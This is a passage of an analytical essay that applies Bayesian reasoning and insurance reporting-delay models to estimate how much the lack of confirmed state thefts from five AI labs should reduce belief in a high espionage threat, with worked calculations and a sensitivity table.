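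If the labs had privately discovered state spies, we would expect them to take steps like these. But we would also expect many of these steps from any company that had grown quickly, held valuable secrets and wanted government contracts. Suppose a lab would have a 90% chance of taking such steps if the threat were high and a 70% chance if it were low. Someone who had put the chance of a high threat at 50% should then raise it only to about 56% after seeing a lab take them.

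Public events explain several of the measures reasonably well. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its security after DeepSeek released a competing model that January, which OpenAI suspected DeepSeek had distilled from OpenAI's models. Prosecutors had charged Linwei Ding the year before, and the public already knew about the intruder in OpenAI's forum. These earlier events could explain why OpenAI hired Mahairas, but the hidden recorder cannot, because staff found it more than a year after the hire. Meta's closed building would also protect its work from rival American companies and from leaks to the press.

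Regulation is a less convincing explanation. No US law requires a lab to meet SL4, and Neuberger would have little reason to ask for stronger requirements if existing ones made labs do enough. A lab's own commitments, its investors and its government customers are more likely sources of pressure.

More disruptive behavior would be more informative. After the Operation Aurora attack, Google spent years rebuilding how its staff connect to internal systems, so that a computer no longer received trust just because it was on the company network. If a lab suddenly stopped training for weeks, replaced all its passwords and keys, or cut its research computers off from outside networks, and no public event explained it, outsiders would have good reason to suspect a serious intrusion. Rosen wants similarly disruptive measures and complains that the labs have not taken them. So far, the labs' behavior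 looks more like concern about what might happen than a response to a discovered disaster, but a lab with an undetected theft would behave the same way.

Official warnings are even weaker evidence. In October, the US congressman Ro Khanna warned that Chinese theft of advanced models could erode America's lead, but a politician can say that without knowing of any theft. Chinese officials issue similar warnings. In September, Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of having used either model against China; he was warning about what the models could do. American officials who warn about Chinese spies may likewise be describing what the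 spies could do, not something they have done.

Chen's article shows that the head of the service accused of directing the aircraft-engine thefts is paying attention to particular American models. A spy agency that fears a model has a reason to examine it closely, and the service could not get access to Mythos just by opening an account. The article makes a motive more plausible, but it is not evidence of an attempted breach.

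The labs may also have become more attractive targets in the past week. On December 2, the NSA warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though it and other officials said in a joint statement that the risk was not immediate or widespread. Mehta reports that, according to US officials, OpenAI and Anthropic had both developed software that could break some encryption standards. A government that stole it might be able to read other countries' secrets, including messages it intercepted and stored years ago. If US officials believe that a foreign state could take this software from a lab, they have reason to insist on the kind of isolation that Rosen describes, even if it slows research. Whether they insist on it will be better evidence of what they believe than another public warning.

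## How far the record should move an estimate

One calculation can combine the confirmation probability, the publication lag and the year states became interested in the labs. It compares two guesses about how often state operators get into a lab and take something important. The high-threat guess is 0.5 successes per lab-year, or one every two years at each lab. The low-threat guess is 0.05, or one every 20 years. The record covers five labs over four years and contains no confirmed thefts.

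Both rates are plausible, though neither is an estimate. The ten large chip companies had about 0.027 documented cases per company per year under a loose definition. If one case in ten becomes public, their true rate would be about 0.27, which is between the two rates.

### If every theft came out at once

Five labs over four years make 20 lab-years, so the expected number of thefts is ten under the high threat and one under the low threat. If thefts happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is e^(−10), or about 0.000045, under the high threat and e^(−1), or about 0.37, under the low threat. Seeing none is therefore about 8,100 times as likely under the low threat. Someone who began 99% sure of the high threat would have to lower that estimate to about 1%.

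People who find the record very reassuring may be assuming that the public learns of every theft as soon as it happens.

### Adding secrecy and delay

Insurers have a similar problem. At any moment some of their customers have had accidents that they have not yet reported, and the insurer must set money aside for these claims. Badescu, Lin and Tang (2015), in *A Marked Cox Model for IBNR Claims*, proved a useful rule for a broad class of models: the rate of reported accidents equals the true rate multiplied by the chance that the customer has reported the accident by now. The same rule works for thefts from labs, except that some thefts never become public at all. The calculation therefore needs three inputs:

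- T is the number of years during which states have been trying to steal from the labs.
- q is the share of thefts that someone will ever publicly confirm as a state's work.
- m is the average number of years between a theft and its confirmation, among the thefts that someone does confirm.

The simplest assumption is that a theft that will eventually be confirmed has the same chance of being confirmed each month until it is. The delays then follow an exponential distribution, which *Copula-based Modeling for IBNR Claim Loss Reserving* (2022) also assumes for insurance claims. The chance that a theft from *a* years ago has been confirmed by now is q × (1 − e^(−a/m)), where q is the chance that it is ever confirmed and m is the average delay in years for thefts that are. If q is 0.3 and m is three years, that chance is 22% for a theft four years ago, 9% for one a year ago and less than 1% for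 one last month.

Adding up these chances over the whole period, from today back to T years ago, gives the effective exposure:

effective exposure per lab = q × [T − m × (1 − e^(−T/m))]

This is how many years of perfect observation would be as informative as the actual record. The calculation below uses T = 4, m = 3 and q = 0.3.

1. T/m is 1.333, and e^(−1.333) is 0.264.
2. Delay costs 3 × (1 − 0.264), or 2.21 years.
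3. That leaves 4 − 2.21, or 1.79 years.
4. Multiplying by q gives 0.537 effective years per lab, or 2.69 effective lab-years for five labs.
5. The expected number of confirmed thefts is 0.5 × 2.69 = 1.34 under the high threat and 0.05 × 2.69 = 0.13 under the low threat.
6. The chance of no confirmed theft is e^(−1.34), or 26%, under the high threat and e^(−0.13), or 87%, under the low threat.

The lack of confirmed breaches therefore favors the low threat by about 3.3 to 1, not 8,100 to 1. If q is 0.1, the five labs provide 0.90 effective lab-years, and the ratio falls to about 1.5 to 1.

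The share of thefts that will ever be confirmed, q, is larger than the confirmation probability d, which includes only thefts confirmed by now. If confirmation takes three years on average and the record covers four years, about 45% of the thefts that will ever be confirmed have been confirmed so far. A q of 0.3 therefore corresponds to a d of about 0.13, and a q of 0.1 to a d of about 0.045. Using d instead of q in the formula counts the delay twice.

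Recent years add very little to the effective exposure. If states became interested only two years ago, the period is halved, but the exposure per lab falls by about 70%, from 1.79q to 0.54q. With q at 0.3, the lack of confirmed breaches then favors the low-threat hypothesis by only 1.4 to 1. The same applies to any lab that became worth stealing from only two years ago.

The lack of confirmed thefts is also weaker evidence about unconfirmed ones than it may seem. *Prediction in a non-homogeneous Poisson cluster model* (2013) shows that, when events occur at random at a known rate, the number already reported and the number still unreported are independent. If the high threat is real, we should expect about 8.7 unconfirmed thefts, whether none or three others have been confirmed. The lack of confirmed thefts lowers the expected number of unconfirmed ones only by making the high threat less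 probable.

### How long the lag might be

An average lag of three years is a compromise between sources that disagree. The shortest lags come from large collections of incidents. *2023 Cyber Activity Balance* (Bund, Zettl-Schabath and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 895 operations that EuRepoC, a European research project, recorded in 2023. The public learned of an operation an average of six months after the attackers first got in, rising to 7.7 months for data theft and 12.8 months when attackers gained access but did nothing further that anyone noticed.

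Public attribution took longer, on average ten months from the start of an operation and 15 months when the attackers had used a zero-day. Attackers who named themselves, such as ransomware gangs, typically did so within about a month, which lowers the average. The average also excludes the 35% of operations whose initiator nobody had identified. EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker* shows that most attributions come within four months but some take 50 months or longer.

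The delay persists even when the law requires companies to report leaks of personal data. Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, studied breaches that companies had to report to state attorneys general. For breaches affecting more than 500 Californians, they estimated an average delay of about ten months for late 2021, up from a little over eight months in early 2012.

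These figures suggest an m of about one year. With q still at 0.3, silence would then favor the low threat by 7.7 to 1. But the figures mostly describe breaches unlike the theft of a lab's secrets, and like the dwell-time figures, they leave out the longest cases. *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (Sangari and Dallal, 2022) mentions a breach at the hotel company Marriott that began in 2014 and became public in 2018, and says that some reports take five to ten years.

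The five well-known thefts from other technology companies had a median lag of about six years. In an exponential distribution the median is about 69% of the mean, so a six-year median implies a mean, m, of about 8.7 years. That is probably too long for the labs, which get much more attention from reporters than NXP did.

### Two readers

The table below changes one input at a time and shows the results for two readers. A worried reader starts with an 80% probability that the threat is high, perhaps because states have stolen from other industries for decades and because, as Mehta reports, security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below RAND's Level 3. A skeptical reader starts at 20%, perhaps because distillation and open-weight models give governments easier ways to get what they want.

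Bayes' rule divides each reader's odds by the figure in the third column. In the first row, the worried reader's odds fall from 4:1 to about 1.2:1, a probability of 54%.

| Inputs | Effective lab-years | Silence favors the low threat by | Worried reader, from 80% | Skeptical reader, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.3, m = 3, T = 4 | 2.7 | 3.3 to 1 | 54% | 7% |
| Fewer confirmations: q = 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 to 1 | 73% | 14% |
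| More confirmations: q = 0.67 | 6.0 | 15 to 1 | 21% | 2% |
| Shorter lag: m = 2 | 3.4 | 4.6 to 1 | 46% | 5% |
| Longer lag: m = 8.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 to 1 | 70% | 13% |
| Start in early 2021: T = 6 | 5.1 | 10 to 1 | 29% | 2% |
| Start in early 2024: T = 3 | 1.7 | 2.1 to 1 | 66% | 11% |

The values of q in the second and third rows correspond roughly to the ends of the range for d, 0.05 and 0.3. If d is 0.1, the middle value, silence favors the low threat by about 2.5 to 1. Within these ranges, the share of thefts that become public affects the result most, and it is also the input with the least direct evidence.

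With all three inputs at their most reassuring values, the lack of confirmed breaches favors the low threat by about 480 to 1. With the least reassuring values, the ratio is 1.1 to 1. Neither combination is believable, because they imply d values of about 0.46 and 0.015, respectively, and even the widest range for d is 0.02 to 0.38.

In every row of the table, the worried reader's odds are 16 times the skeptical reader's, as they were at the start. Neither reader's starting estimate should already reflect the lack of confirmed breaches. A skeptic who arrived at 20% partly for that reason would be counting the same evidence twice.

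Before accounting for the lack of confirmed breaches, the worried reader expected about 8.2 thefts across the five labs, and the skeptical reader expected 2.8. With the inputs in the first row, these fall to about 5.1 and 1.4. Even the skeptic should still put the chance that at least one theft has occurred at about 61%, but that figure comes from the assumptions, since even the low-threat case assumes one theft in 20 lab-years.

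### If someone confirmed one case

In the same model with q at 0.3, a single confirmed theft would favor the high threat by about 3 to 1. When the average number of confirmed cases is μ, the chance of exactly one is μ × e^(−μ). That chance is 1.34 × 0.26, or 35%, under the high threat and 0.13 × 0.87, or 12%, under the low threat. The worried reader would end at 92% instead of 54%, and the skeptic at 43% instead of 7%.

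One case multiplies the odds of the high threat by ten compared with silence, because the high rate is ten times the low one. This factor does not depend on q, m or T. With q at 0.3 and a three-year lag, about six years of silence at five labs would lower the odds as much as one case raises them. How a single case is classified can therefore matter more than the entire four-year record.

One case has this effect only because we would expect so few confirmations under the high threat. If every theft became public immediately, we would expect ten confirmed cases under the high threat, and finding only one would favor the low threat by about 810 to 1.

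The count of confirmed state breaches at AI labs is zero, and Abdulrahman Alfozan's case would change that only if OpenAI, a government or a court tied the alleged recordings to a state.

A confirmed case belongs in the calculation only if the two rates cover that kind of event. If 0.5 and 0.05 describe break-ins by foreign hackers, a recruited employee with a microphone is not evidence for either rate. If they describe all state thefts, including those by insiders, then q must be an average over all of them, and insider thefts are probably harder to confirm. Suppose half of state thefts are break-ins with a q of 0.3 and half are insider thefts with a q of 0.05. With the resulting average q of 0.175, the absence of confirmed cases favors the low threat by only 2 to 1, and one confirmed case favors the high threat by about 5 to 1.

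The rates would have to change again to include Linwei Ding, who apparently acted for himself, or the Axios malware, which reached OpenAI by accident. Someone who widens the definition to include a case but keeps the rates for the narrower definition will overestimate the threat.

A confirmation can also be wrong. If we expected 0.1 false confirmations over the four years whatever the true rate of theft, one confirmed case would favor the high threat by about 1.8 to 1 instead of 3 to 1.

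### Where the model is too simple

The true rate may be neither 0.5 nor 0.05, and how strongly silence favors the low threat depends on which higher rate it is compared with. With the inputs in the table's first row, silence favors the low threat over a rate of two thefts per lab-year by nearly 190 to 1. It favors the low threat over a rate of 0.2 by only 1.5 to 1, although 0.2 would still mean an average of one theft a year across the five labs.

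The labs are not independent either, and the number of events depends on how linked breaches are counted. Avanzi and colleagues describe a 2017 breach at Sabre, a travel technology company, that appears as a single event in one well-known database, while the attorneys general's records count Sabre and each affected client separately. If every state campaign reached all five labs and either became public at all of them or stayed secret at all of them, the five labs would provide no more evidence than one, and the lack of confirmed breaches would favor the low threat by only 1.3 to 1.

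Uncertainty about q also weakens the evidence, even if the average value is right, because silence is partly a sign that q is low. If q is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, the average is still 0.3, but silence favors the low threat by about 2.4 to 1 instead of 3.3 to 1. A reader who is unsure about q should therefore calculate the chance of silence for each possible value of q and average those chances, rather than averaging q first.

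The exponential lag is another simplification. Sangari and Dallal found that delays in their data peaked twice, soon after the incident and again much later. They fitted the delays with a mixture of two distributions and estimated that organizations discover only 8% to 18% of incidents right away. If every confirmation instead took exactly three years, only thefts from the first of the four years could be public by now. The lack of confirmed breaches would then favor the low threat by about 2 to 1.

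Most of these corrections make silence less informative. One that could make it more informative is a higher q for thefts of weights.

None of the corrections accounts for how much harm a theft does. Stealing outdated product plans counts as one event, the same as stealing an unreleased model. A reader could accept that the threat is low and still want expensive security if one theft per lab every 20 years would do enough damage.

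### Why counting incidents does not rank attackers

Because criminal breaches are likelier to become public than state breaches, correcting for the difference can reverse the ranking that the public record suggests.

A hypothetical record lists 16 confirmed breaches by criminals and two by states. If the public learns of 80% of criminal breaches but only 8% of state breaches, the best estimates of the true numbers are 20 for criminals (16/0.8) and 25 for states (2/0.08). States would have broken in more often, although criminals appear eight times as often in the record. If the public learns of 20% of state breaches instead, the estimate for states falls to ten, below the estimate for criminals. The ranking therefore depends on the share of state breaches that becomes public, which nobody has measured.

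Sangari and Dallal also correct their monthly totals by dividing by the share of incidents that have become public, but they had large numbers of incidents. An estimate from two cases is very rough. If each state breach had an 8% chance of being confirmed, ten breaches would have a 19% chance of producing at least two confirmed cases, and 55 would have a 17% chance of producing no more than two.

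The method fails completely when there are no confirmed cases, as with state thefts from labs under the strict definition. Dividing zero by any percentage gives an estimate of zero, even though ten state breaches would have a 43% chance of leaving no confirmed case.

Changes in reported breaches over time can mislead in the same way. Avanzi and colleagues cite Australia, where notifications of data breaches rose by 712% in the first year after reporting became mandatory. Actual breaches almost certainly did not rise that much. If a new law made labs disclose state intrusions, a sudden increase in reported cases would be poor evidence that states had become more active.

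Even a perfect count of breaches would measure only how often each type of attacker succeeds. If 20 criminal breaches exposed customers' email addresses and one state breach took the weights of an unreleased model, the state could still be the greater threat.
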